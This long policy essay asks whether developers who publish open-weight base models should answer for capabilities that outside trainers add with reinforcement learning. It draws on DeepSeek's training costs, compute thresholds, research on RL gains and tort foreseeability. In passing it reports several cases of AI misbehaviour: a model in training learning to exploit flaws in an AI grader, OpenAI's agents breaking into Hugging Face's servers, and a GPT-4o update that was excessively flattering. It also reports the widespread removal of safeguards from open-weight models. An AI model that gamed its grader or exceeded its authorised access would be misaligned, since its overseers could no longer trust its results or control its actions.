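# Should Developers Who Release Open-Weight Base Models Answer for Capabilities Others Add by Reinforcement Learning?

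## Base models, open weights and reinforcement learning by others

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta publish open-weight language models. Some of these are base models, which have been trained on large amounts of text but not yet trained to follow instructions, refuse requests or reason at length. People outside the company can do this further training. One method, reinforcement learning (RL) on problems with checkable answers, can greatly improve a model's abilities for a small fraction of what the base model cost. The person who does this may have no connection with the publisher, and a third person may use the result to do serious harm. Lawmakers, companies and researchers disagree about who should test for that risk beforehand and who should answer for any harm afterwards.

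### Pretraining and the base model

A developer pretrains a model by splitting text into fragments called tokens and having the model predict each next token. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, also called weights, to make the right tokens slightly more likely. After trillions of tokens, the developer has a very large file of numbers that can continue almost any kind of text, including worked mathematics and computer code.

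The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the base model it released in December 2024 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, because a routing step picks a few of the network's many separate blocks. The smaller number largely determines how much arithmetic the training takes.

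A base model is awkward to use directly. Given a question, it may answer it or produce five more questions, since both are plausible continuations of the text. Developers therefore normally add post-training, in which they fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, then apply some form of reinforcement learning. During post-training they also teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. DeepSeek released V3 both as a base model (V3-Base) and as a post-trained chat model.

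### What happens after release

A releaser, meaning a developer that trains a model and publishes its weights, cannot take the weights back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model that ran only on servers under its control. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it is an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. OpenAI could stop offering the file, but existing copies would still work.

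The releaser also cannot see how people use the model. The developer of a closed model can monitor traffic, check who its customers are and block some of them. Users run an open-weight model on their own hardware and can switch off any filter that came with it. Several parties, often in different countries, may then modify and republish the model in turn, and Casper and colleagues note that such chains make it harder to work out who is accountable for a harm. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that users had downloaded DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model 10.9 million times by the time *Nature* published the company's paper on it in 2025, but DeepSeek cannot tell from that count what they did with it.

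People want open weights for much the same reasons. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues point out in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) that academic safety research often depends on retraining models, and that volunteers can adapt a model to a minority language that no large developer would support. Open weights can also help with security work. CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, safety filters on closed models blocked some of Hugging Face's attempts to investigate, so it used open-weight models instead.

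A later trainer is anyone who trains a released model further without acting for the releaser. Later trainers do two different things, which public discussion often confuses. Safeguard removal makes a model comply with requests it was trained to refuse, without making it more capable. It is very common. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", the usual name for one removal method. Enhancement increases what the model can do. Chan and colleagues warned in 2023 that downloadable weights let people add capabilities without paying for pretraining, and that regulators would struggle to impose expensive safety tests on scattered and possibly anonymous developers. They also thought that year's models were too weak to help much with a chemical attack, their main example. For base models, enhancement matters more than safeguard removal, because they have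 had little or no refusal training to remove.

### Reasoning RL, step by step

Reasoning RL is the form of enhancement that has changed the argument most. DeepSeek describes one run in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from V3-Base, used no human-written solutions, and produced a model called R1-Zero. Each step of the training went like this:

1. The system draws 32 questions from a pool of problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and the model writes 16 separate answers to each.
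2. A program checks every answer. For mathematics it compares the final result with the known one, and for code it runs the submission against test cases.
3. Each answer gets a reward for being correct, plus a reward for keeping to a set format.
4. The system compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the other 15 answers to the same question.
5. An update to the weights makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. The algorithm limits how far any one update can move the model.

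DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps. The comparison in the fourth step uses a simple formula. If r is an answer's reward, its "advantage" is

A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and the reward depends only on correctness, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of roughly +1.7 and each wrong one roughly −0.6, so the update shifts the model strongly towards the four right answers. But if all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and comparing them gives the update no direction.

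Reinforcement learning needs a base model that already solves some of the hard problems some of the time. *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, an analysis by the AI-computing research organisation Epoch AI, argues that the method works much better on a strong base because the model earns rewards more often at the start. The releaser's work therefore affects what a later trainer can achieve, even when the two never meet.

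Besides a base model, reinforcement learning requires hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power. The checker is often the difficult part. DeepSeek could not build dependable automatic rewards for tasks such as writing, and it found that when another model assigns the reward, the model being trained tends to learn to exploit the grader's flaws over long training. Training on problems that a program can check raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on a 2024 mathematics competition for American high-school students.

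R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek went back to V3-Base to train R1. It used readable examples first, then RL, then about 800,000 supervised samples, and finally a round of RL that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. A later trainer who cares only about ability could skip that last round. R1-Zero's rewards covered correctness and format, and nothing in them discouraged harmful answers.

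### What the two stages cost

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into a model. A standard estimate allows 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, 2 for making the prediction and 4 for working out the correction. For V3-Base that gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 2.664 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips for pretraining and 119,000 for teaching the model to handle long documents, or 2.78 million for the base model. Post-training for the chat version added only 5,000, bringing the total to 2.79 million GPU-hours, or about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour.

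The R1 stage was far smaller. DeepSeek lists 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating the supervised data and 41,000 for R1 itself, a total of 147,000 hours, or $294,000 at the same price. The company first disclosed this figure in the supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the cost at around $1 million, using batch-size guesses that turned out to be too high.

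The R1 stage used about 5 percent as many GPU-hours as training the base model. The percentage was probably lower in FLOP, because GPU-hours measure time on a chip, not the amount of arithmetic done. In RL, the model spends much of each step writing long answers one token at a time, which leaves much of the chip's capacity idle. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version, describes several engineering measures to cut this waste, such as running the answer checks while the chips are busy with other work.

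Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes in its cost estimates that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5 to 20 percent in RL. Applying the RL range to 147,000 hours at the H800's usual 16-bit peak gives between 2.6×10^22 and 1.0×10^23 FLOP, or roughly 1 to 3 percent of the base model's compute. This calculation is rough, and DeepSeek has not published such a figure, but it suggests that 5 percent is somewhat high.

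DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 excludes earlier research and trial runs, and its figure for R1 excludes preparatory experiments on a smaller model. A newcomer would also have to pay for staff, data and failed attempts, but can now read about the training methods that DeepSeek had to work out for itself.

V3 and R1 also differ from the situation at issue because DeepSeek trained the base model and did the reinforcement learning itself. But it published V3-Base too, so an outsider with the money and skill could have started from the same weights.

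DeepSeek has since moved on to V4, and claims in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that the strongest version beats all earlier open models across the paper's reasoning tests. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the latest base model performs about as well as the V4-Pro base while activating at most 16 billion parameters, compared with 49 billion for V4-Pro. Activating fewer parameters means less arithmetic per token, so the newer base should also be cheaper for others to train further.

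### Compute thresholds

Several laws use training compute to decide which developers carry extra duties. They set a compute threshold, and the duties apply to models trained with more than that number of floating-point operations (FLOP). The main attraction of a threshold is that a developer can calculate training compute in advance, before there is a model to test. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It says the threshold is meant to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced ones so far, and puts the cost of training at that level in the tens of millions of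 euros. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP.

A compute threshold is poorly suited to later training that uses little compute. V3-Base, at 3.3×10^24 FLOP, is at about a third of the European threshold. Adding R1's training, even at a generous estimate of 5 percent, raises the total only to 3.5×10^24, although that training changes the model's abilities a great deal. The figure is smaller still if a regulator counts only the later training. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) puts the typical cost of fine-tuning at under 1 percent of the original training cost. A very large base model is over the threshold before any later training begins, so that training cannot trigger it, and each trainer's duties depend on how the law divides them.

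### Two cases

Each rule can be tested against the same two invented cases, which involve the same people. Releaser R trains a base model and publishes the weights. Trainer T, who has no connection with R, downloads them, adds reasoning RL and publishes the result. User U downloads T's model and does serious harm with it.

| | Small case | Large case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R's base | 3.3×10^24 FLOP | 3×10^26 FLOP |
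| T's reasoning RL | about 1.7×10^23 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| T's training relative to the base | about 5% | about 3% |
| Total | about 3.5×10^24 FLOP | 3.1×10^26 FLOP |
| Against the EU line (10^25) | about a third of it | 31 times over |
| Against the California line (10^26) | far below | 3 times over |

In the small case, T carries out the second stage of training, which turns V3 into R1. The 5 percent figure is a share of GPU-hours, and using it as a share of FLOP probably overstates T's part. T would pay between $294,000, the cost for R1, and about $2 million, depending on how well it uses its chips. A start-up, a university group with a grant or a moderately well-funded criminal organisation could afford that.

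The large case has no such anchor, and its figures are round numbers chosen to put R's base above both thresholds. T's share is similar, but its RL run alone uses as much compute as the whole European threshold. By the Commission's estimate, that much compute costs tens of millions of euros, and the run probably costs more because RL uses chips inefficiently. A T of that size has lawyers and money, and a regulator could find it.

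One answer is that R should bear the duties. R made the most expensive part, decided to publish it, and had a chance to train the model further beforehand to see what capabilities resulted. But R didn't choose T's problems or rewards, and couldn't have stopped T once the weights were out.

Another is that T should bear them, since T's training produced the last gain in ability and T is the one who knows what it was for. This looks more workable in the large case than in the small one, where T may be hard to identify or unable to pay for the damage.

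The remaining candidate is whoever holds a model that meets a capability trigger, which applies duties when a model reaches a stated level in capability tests, regardless of the compute used to make it. The trigger would bind R if the base model already reached that level, and T if only the enhanced model did. In the small case, it could therefore apply to T, whom neither compute threshold would cover. This depends on someone testing R's base model or T's enhanced model before U downloads anything.

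## What later training adds, and whose capability it is

In both worked cases, how much of the enhanced model is R's work depends on what T's training did. That training may have given the model a new ability, or it may have made the model show more often an ability it already had from R's pretraining. Since 2025, researchers have run many experiments to distinguish the two, nearly all on mathematics, code and puzzles, where a program can check the answers.

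### Enhancement, elicitation and safeguard removal

All three can end with a model that gives a dangerous answer where the released version gave none. They differ in what the model could do beforehand:

- In safeguard removal, the model could already produce the answer but had learned to refuse.
- In elicitation, the model could produce the answer but seldom did in response to a plain request. Better prompts, tools, many attempts or a little fine-tuning bring it out.
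- In enhancement, training after release raises performance on a fixed set of tasks above what a competent tester could have got from the released weights, using good prompts and a stated number of attempts.

Whether a gain from RL counts as enhancement or elicitation depends heavily on the stated number of attempts. Almost any successful RL run counts as enhancement if the tester gets one attempt per problem, but much of the same gain looks like elicitation if the tester gets a thousand. It therefore helps to distinguish gains in reliability from gains in reach. A gain in reliability means the model more often solves, on the first attempt, problems it could already solve occasionally. A gain in reach means it solves problems on which the released model failed every time.

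An ability can also be missing from the base altogether, and then later training has a harder job. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained several models of 6.9 billion parameters, removing text about dual-use biology from the data for some of them. Fine-tuning usually undoes ordinary safeguards within a few hundred steps. The filtered models held out against 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training on text related to biological threats. Someone who fine-tunes an ordinary model on such text mostly uncovers knowledge that is already there, while someone who fine-tunes a filtered model has to teach it. (O'Brien and colleagues measured this with harmless stand-in questions, and the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt.)

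But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 percent of the 550 billion used to pretrain those models. In the small case, T has about 5 percent of the base model's compute, enough to train on a share of new text roughly 90 times as large. So adding an ability that R left out takes more compute, but T might still have enough. R also has imperfect control over what goes into the model. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, but also report that one attempt at filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss.

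### One attempt against many

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, or from about 5 of the 30 problems to about 23. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives the final score as 71.0, presumably from an earlier version of DeepSeek's paper.) Part of the rise came from allowing the model to write longer answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the score jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens.

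These scores are averages over single attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, examined what happens when the base model gets many attempts. They used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k answers is right. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then

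pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 1 percent of its attempts has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If it solves the problem on only 0.1 percent of its attempts, the chance is about 23 percent.

They compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with RL-trained versions of the same models, using the same prompts and no worked examples. For coding and visual problems they started from models that already had some post-training. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B, from Alibaba's Qwen family of open-weight models, and tested it on two sets of mathematics problems, of which Omni-MATH is the harder. The scores are percentages of problems solved:

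| | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 34.5 | 96.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 steps of RL | 74.4 | 97.2 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 450 steps of RL | 76.3 | 95.4 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model is far ahead of the base model. With 256 attempts, the base model catches up, and on Omni-MATH it leads the model given the longer training by 5 points. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in other model families and in coding. Of the 30 AIME problems, a Qwen base model solved 23 at least once, and its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a range of about 50 coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including just one that the starting model had not solved.

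A model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right number through bad reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the answers to the hardest problems that the models solved in a set of school-level word problems. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 it had produced at least one sound line of reasoning. Guessing is also nearly impossible in the coding tests, because a program has to pass every test case.

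A smaller study, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It looked at 29 school-level problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The model from before RL solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

### Longer training

The training runs in these experiments were small. The 450-step run in the table produced about 460,000 answers, while R1-Zero's training produced over 5 million from a much larger model. At 2 FLOP per parameter to generate each token and 6 to train on it, the 450-step run used at most about 2×10^20 FLOP. T's run in the small case is about 800 times bigger. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more RL would take a model beyond what its base can do. They suggest that training in which the model acts over several turns and sees the results might do so.

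Some later work reports gains from longer training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes prolonged training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using measures to keep its answers varied and periodically resetting the reference model that limits how far training can drift. Scores rose by 14.7 percent in mathematics and 13.9 percent in coding, but by 54.8 percent on logic puzzles. The starting model had already been trained heavily on mathematical reasoning, so one plausible reading is that RL adds most where earlier training did least. The higher scores don't show whether the starting model could have solved the same puzzles with enough attempts.

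*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also reports that 2,000 further steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 percent on a lenient measure, which looks more like learning. The paper calls this a modest real gain in reasoning, on top of a much larger effect from learning to format answers properly. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, contrary to Yue and colleagues, that RL can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model if the trainer puts the problems in a suitable order.

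*Select and Improve* (2026) may be the most useful of the 2026 results because it was a controlled experiment, so the researchers knew exactly what the models had seen. It first trained models by example to solve artificial problems by reasoning forwards, backwards or with a mixture of the two, and then applied RL. Models that knew only one strategy learned to extend it from problems of two to five steps to problems of six to nine steps, so RL did add to what they could do. But they levelled off at about 60 percent (forwards) or 50 percent (backwards), and hardly improved on problems that needed the strategy they had never seen. Models that knew both strategies did better because RL could teach them when to use each one.

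Short reinforcement learning runs on mathematics and code mostly make a model more reliable at problems it can already solve. Longer runs also seem to help it solve some problems it couldn't before, mainly by extending skills it already has.

### Why the same training helps one base more than another

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compares how two base models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, improved under identical RL. The task was Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models did poorly at first, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60 percent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 percent.

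Gandhi and colleagues traced the difference to habits in the base models' writing. Qwen already tended to check its results and abandon approaches that weren't working. Llama rarely did either, so RL had little to strengthen in it.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on worked examples of the habits it lacked, such as checking and backtracking. After this training, Llama matched Qwen under the same RL, even when every example reached a wrong answer. Examples filled with placeholder text of the same length did not help. Further pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in these habits also let Llama match Qwen. That pretraining takes about 1.5×10^17 FLOP by the usual estimate, a tiny fraction of any legal threshold.

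R's choice of pretraining data can double what T gets from the same work. But T can make up for a poor base model with very little work if T knows what is missing, at least in a 3-billion-parameter model playing one arithmetic game.

DeepSeek's experience with larger models only partly fits this. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that RL did not meaningfully improve the AIME results of a 7-billion-parameter model or a 16-billion-parameter one, and that gains appeared only in models with at least 32 billion parameters. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because DeepSeek also used RL alone to get Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, to 22.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, against 7.9 percent for the version that its developer had trained to follow instructions. DeepSeek chose that base because it came out before the first reasoning models and so couldn't have learned from their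 output. That can't be ruled out for V3-Base, whose training data included web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek itself also says that exposure to a great deal of mathematics and code lets the base produce plausible solutions for RL to select from.

### Training on random rewards

In "Spurious Rewards" (2025), Shao and colleagues trained models with rewards that had nothing to do with whether an answer was right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, reports that RL with correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 29.1 points, while RL with random rewards raised it by 21.4, nearly three quarters as much. Random rewards can't teach a model which answers are correct, so those 21.4 points must have come from something already in the model.

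The gains from random rewards may reflect memorization rather than ability. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH500 problem, the same Qwen model reconstructed the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model, which suggests that Qwen had seen many of them in training. The gains also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that this kind of training switches the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers.

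*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead examines how the algorithm's limit on each update affects the variety of the model's answers. Its experiments used training problems that its authors believe Qwen had not seen. Shao and colleagues also pointed to the update limit, which they say amplifies Qwen's existing habit of working through mathematics in the style of computer code.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports the effect in OLMo-2 and Llama models as well as Qwen. It had seemed peculiar to Qwen because Llama and OLMo-2 models gained little or got worse in earlier tests. The paper's experiments replaced the problems with random tokens, kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and rewarded answers at random. The score of one version of OLMo-2 rose from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent on problems outside the training set. Without the instruction, the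 outcome was very different. The paper reports the same pattern for a Qwen and a Llama model.

The causes are still disputed, but the rise from 20.5 to 68.5 percent is much better described as elicitation by training than as enhancement, because the rewards carried no information about correctness. Before-and-after scores on one attempt can't show which definition applies, and someone who saw only those scores would call the rise a large enhancement.

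### Models with several makers

Later trainers also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek did this with Qwen and Llama models, using about 800,000 samples generated with R1. The evidence that training extends what a model can do is much stronger for distillation than for RL. Yue and colleagues found that the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen clearly outperformed its base model however many attempts they allowed. In DeepSeek's comparison, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0 percent on AIME after more than 10,000 steps of RL, and 72.6 percent after distillation from R1.

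Other developers have since built on the distilled models. DeepCoder-14B, for example, is a coding model made by applying RL to DeepSeek's distilled version of a Qwen model. Under the definitions above, Alibaba supplied the base, DeepSeek probably added reach by distillation, and DeepCoder's developers added mainly reliability, since Yue and colleagues saw the usual catching-up pattern when they tested it. The model in *Scaling Up RL* was also built on a distilled model.

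Considering only R and T therefore leaves out other contributors. In the Countdown experiment, the examples that helped Llama improve came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model made by Anthropic, and a larger Qwen model rewrote the extra pretraining text. If T distils from a third company's model, some of the new ability comes from neither R nor T.

### The argument that the ability is the releaser's

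The case for treating the enhanced model's abilities as R's work goes roughly like this:

1. A model has an ability if it can do the task within a number of attempts that someone could realistically afford.
2. On the problems that RL improves, base models nearly always pass that test already.
3. RL therefore mostly selects among things the base can do.
4. Whoever put an ability into a model answers for it.
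5. So R answers for what T's model can do.

The definition of ability in the first step is reasonable for a few hundred attempts, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would succeed with an astronomical number. But the definition assumes that someone can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. In the experiments, a program did this by checking each attempt against the correct answer. Without the correct answers, extra attempts may help very little. When DeepSeek had GPT-4o answer each AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer, GPT-4o's score rose only from 9.3 to 13.4 percent. GPT-4o is a finished chat model, but the same difficulty applies to base models.

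The claim that base models can already solve these problems is well supported for short RL runs on mathematics and code. The evidence is weaker for long runs, and the claim fails for distillation. None of these experiments tested it on the tasks that matter most here, such as planning an attack or working in a laboratory. The random-reward results support the claim about selection, though *Select and Improve* shows that selecting and practising known strategies can also enable a model to solve longer problems.

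Who answers for a capability is a moral or legal question, so no experiment can settle it. If origin alone decided the answer, responsibility would pass through R to the people who wrote the web pages in its training data, and in V3-Base's case partly to OpenAI. Hardly anyone would accept that. If R is responsible, it must be for some further reason, such as its decision to publish or what it knew at the time.

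### The argument that reliability is the trainer's addition

The opposing argument starts from what U can do with a model, which depends on the answers U gets and whether U can tell good ones from bad. Someone following instructions for a dangerous procedure can't try 256 versions, because each failure costs money, risks discovery or injures the person doing it. A model that is right once in a hundred attempts is close to useless to that user, and T's training makes it useful.

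The effect grows when a task has many steps. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and the base model gets each right 35 percent of the time and the enhanced model 74 percent, much like the MATH500 scores above. If the steps are independent and U can't check any of them along the way, the base model gets the whole plan right about once in 36,000 attempts and the enhanced model about once in 20. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that the model's better reasoning can make the dangerous plans it gives more workable.

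This argument is weaker when U can check each step. Someone writing software to break into a computer can often test each part on their own machine. If U checks after every step, the same ten-step plan would take about 29 attempts with the base model and 14 with the enhanced one, so T's training would do little more than save some time. This comparison assumes that the base model can attempt every step. T can also reply that many others could have done the same training, although that doesn't make T's contribution less real.

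### What follows for R and T

If the releaser's argument is right, R answers for whatever repeated sampling of its base model could have produced, whether or not T ever trains it. R couldn't defend itself by pointing to a low score on single attempts, since a model that scored 34.5 percent with one attempt scored 96.2 percent with 256. It is also hard to accept that T would answer for very little, even after raising the number of AIME problems a model solves from 5 to 23.

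If the trainer's argument is right, T would answer for the difference between the model it downloaded and the one it published. T is well placed to measure that difference because it has both models. R would still answer for what the base model could do as released, including anything a user could get from it with many attempts and an easy way to check them.

The evidence favours crediting R and T with different kinds of gain. R supplied most of the knowledge and the occasional successes that RL builds on, while T supplied the reliability and any new reach that came from its own training data. In the small case, where T's run resembles R1's, reliability is probably the larger part of what T added, so T's contribution depends heavily on whether U could check the answers. In the large case, T spends 10^25 FLOP on RL, about 60 times as much, and the results on longer training suggest that more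 of the gain could be new reach. None of the experiments here comes near that scale, so R's share is much less certain in this case.

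## What a releaser could foresee

One reason to hold R answerable for capabilities that T's training adds is that R could have foreseen them. A result is foreseeable if a reasonable developer in R's position would have recognised it as a real possibility at the time of release, given what R knew and could have found out with reasonable effort. This doesn't depend on whether anyone at R actually considered the possibility, or on anything discovered after release.

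For a base model, this breaks down into three questions:

- Will someone outside the company apply RL to it?
- How much more capable will that make it?
- Will the gain reach a field where it could help someone do serious harm, such as biology or breaking into computers?

A releaser may be certain that others will train its model further but have little idea whether the result could help anyone make a weapon.

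### The legal test

In English law and the systems based on it, a careless person generally pays only for harm of a foreseeable kind. The leading case is *The Wagon Mound (No. 1)*, from 1961. A ship's crew let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour, where molten metal from welding set it alight, and the fire damaged a wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. The Privy Council therefore held that they did not have to pay for the fire, even though their carelessness had caused it.

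The exact course of events doesn't have to be foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an unforeseeable explosion burned him badly. He won in the House of Lords because burns were a foreseeable result of a child playing with a paraffin lamp.

American law reaches a similar result with different wording. Section 29 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. If someone hands a child a loaded gun and she drops it on her toe, that person is not liable for the broken toe, because the risk that made the conduct wrongful was that the gun would go off.

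On either test, R need not have foreseen who T would be, which problems T would train on or what U would plan. R does need to have foreseen the kind of harm, and a lot depends on how broadly a court describes it. "Someone misuses a more capable version of the model" covers nearly everything. "Someone grows a pathogen with help from a model trained on geometry problems" covers almost nothing. The Restatement's wording suggests a level in between, since it refers back to whatever made the release careless. If R should have worried about helping unskilled people to make biological weapons, then that is the kind of harm, whichever training run led to it. (U's crime also stands between R and the victim, and courts have separate rules for such intervening acts.)

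### What people predicted in 2023

Anyone who publishes weights can expect others to change them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) treats modification by anyone as part of what open release means. It was harder to predict how much a cheap modification could achieve.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how much techniques such as better prompts, access to tools and fine-tuning improve a trained model. Scores on different tests are hard to compare, so they converted each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain". If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score after enhancement, and an unenhanced model would need training compute C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C. Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and the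 fine-tuning was cheap.

In the small case, R's base took 3.3×10^24 FLOP. With a gain of 5, T's model would perform on the task in question like a plain model trained with

5 × 3.3×10^24 ≈ 1.7×10^25 FLOP

That is above the European threshold, although the compute actually used is only about a third of it.

Davidson and colleagues recommended a "safety buffer", meaning that a developer should take protective measures at a lower level of capability than the one it considers dangerous, so that the model stays below the dangerous level even after others improve it. If R thinks plain models become dangerous at around 10^25 FLOP, a buffer for a fivefold gain means taking precautions from 2×10^24 FLOP, and the small-case base is already past that. In practice, developers would apply the buffer to test results, for example by counting a task as passed at a low success rate. Anthropic's policy at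 the time, which Davidson and colleagues cite, set that rate at 10 percent. That rule suits RL well because RL makes occasional successes more frequent.

They also thought developers could use a smaller buffer if they monitored how people used the model and cut off risky uses. R can do neither after an open release, so by the same reasoning it needs a larger buffer.

The figure of 5 is rough. Davidson and colleagues took their numbers from other people's papers and ran no experiments. Gains were often confined to one kind of task, and a very high figure may only mean that extra pretraining does little for that task. But they wrote that models such as GPT-4 or the open-weight Llama 2 might later become significantly more capable in certain areas with only minor changes. One technique they surveyed was close to reasoning RL. A model wrote coding puzzles and solutions, a program checked the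 solutions, and the model then trained on the correct ones. This used about 0.04 percent as much compute as the original training, and the smallest model gained more from it than from a 22-fold increase in training compute, at least when it had 100 attempts per problem.

Chan and colleagues focused on who could afford such training. They pointed to a method that cuts the number of parameters to adjust by a factor of 10,000, and to ways for volunteers to pool ordinary computers over slow connections. They expected the falling cost to help attackers more than defenders on balance, though they were unsure about particular fields such as computer security. Their argument assumed that an attacker could find suitable training data. R1-Zero later showed that, for problems with checkable answers, this data need not include worked solutions.

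The general warning was therefore public by the end of 2023. In March 2024, METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed a safety margin that explicitly covered improvements by malicious or reckless outsiders, but nobody had a good way to set its size. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, an early attempt to predict such improvements over time, relies on a lot of guesswork, which it describes as "not always well-justified".

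### Four releases

A releaser's position has changed quickly since then:

| Release | Would others apply RL? | How large a gain? | Would it reach a dangerous field? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, September 2024 | Likely | Hard to guess | A first hint |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base, December 2024 | Very likely | Hard for outsiders to guess, easier for DeepSeek | A first hint |
| Qwen3, April 2025 | Certain | Roughly known for mathematics and code | Plausible |
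| A strong base model in late 2026 | Certain | Predictable in mathematics for a known method | A possibility the releaser has to take seriously |

OpenAI announced o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 and said that performance kept rising with more reinforcement learning (RL). Alibaba released Qwen2.5 a week later, which left little time to rethink the release, and OpenAI hadn't explained its method. But DeepSeek had published the algorithm it would later use for R1 in a paper that February, and Alibaba itself used RL on the mathematics models in the Qwen2.5 family, so it could expect outsiders to try the same. It had much less reason to expect that a short RL run would more than double Qwen2.5-7B's single-attempt score on MATH500, as Yue and colleagues found the following year. OpenAI rated o1-preview a "medium" risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear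 threats, one level above GPT-4o, but didn't show how much of the increase came from RL.

DeepSeek published V3-Base on 26 December 2024, 25 days before R1. By then outsiders had at least one detailed public recipe for RL with automatic checking, though no public result on the scale of R1. DeepSeek knew more than outsiders because it already had a reasoning model when it released the base. Its technical report on V3 describes training the chat version on answers from a model in the R1 series. Since foreseeability includes what the developer itself knows, DeepSeek would have had a weaker excuse in December than Alibaba had in September.

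When Alibaba released Qwen3 at the end of April 2025, R1's method had been public for three months, and several groups had published open systems for reproducing it. Alibaba had also used reasoning RL to make the finished Qwen3 models. By then, it could have foreseen that RL on the base models might produce a large gain in mathematics or code.

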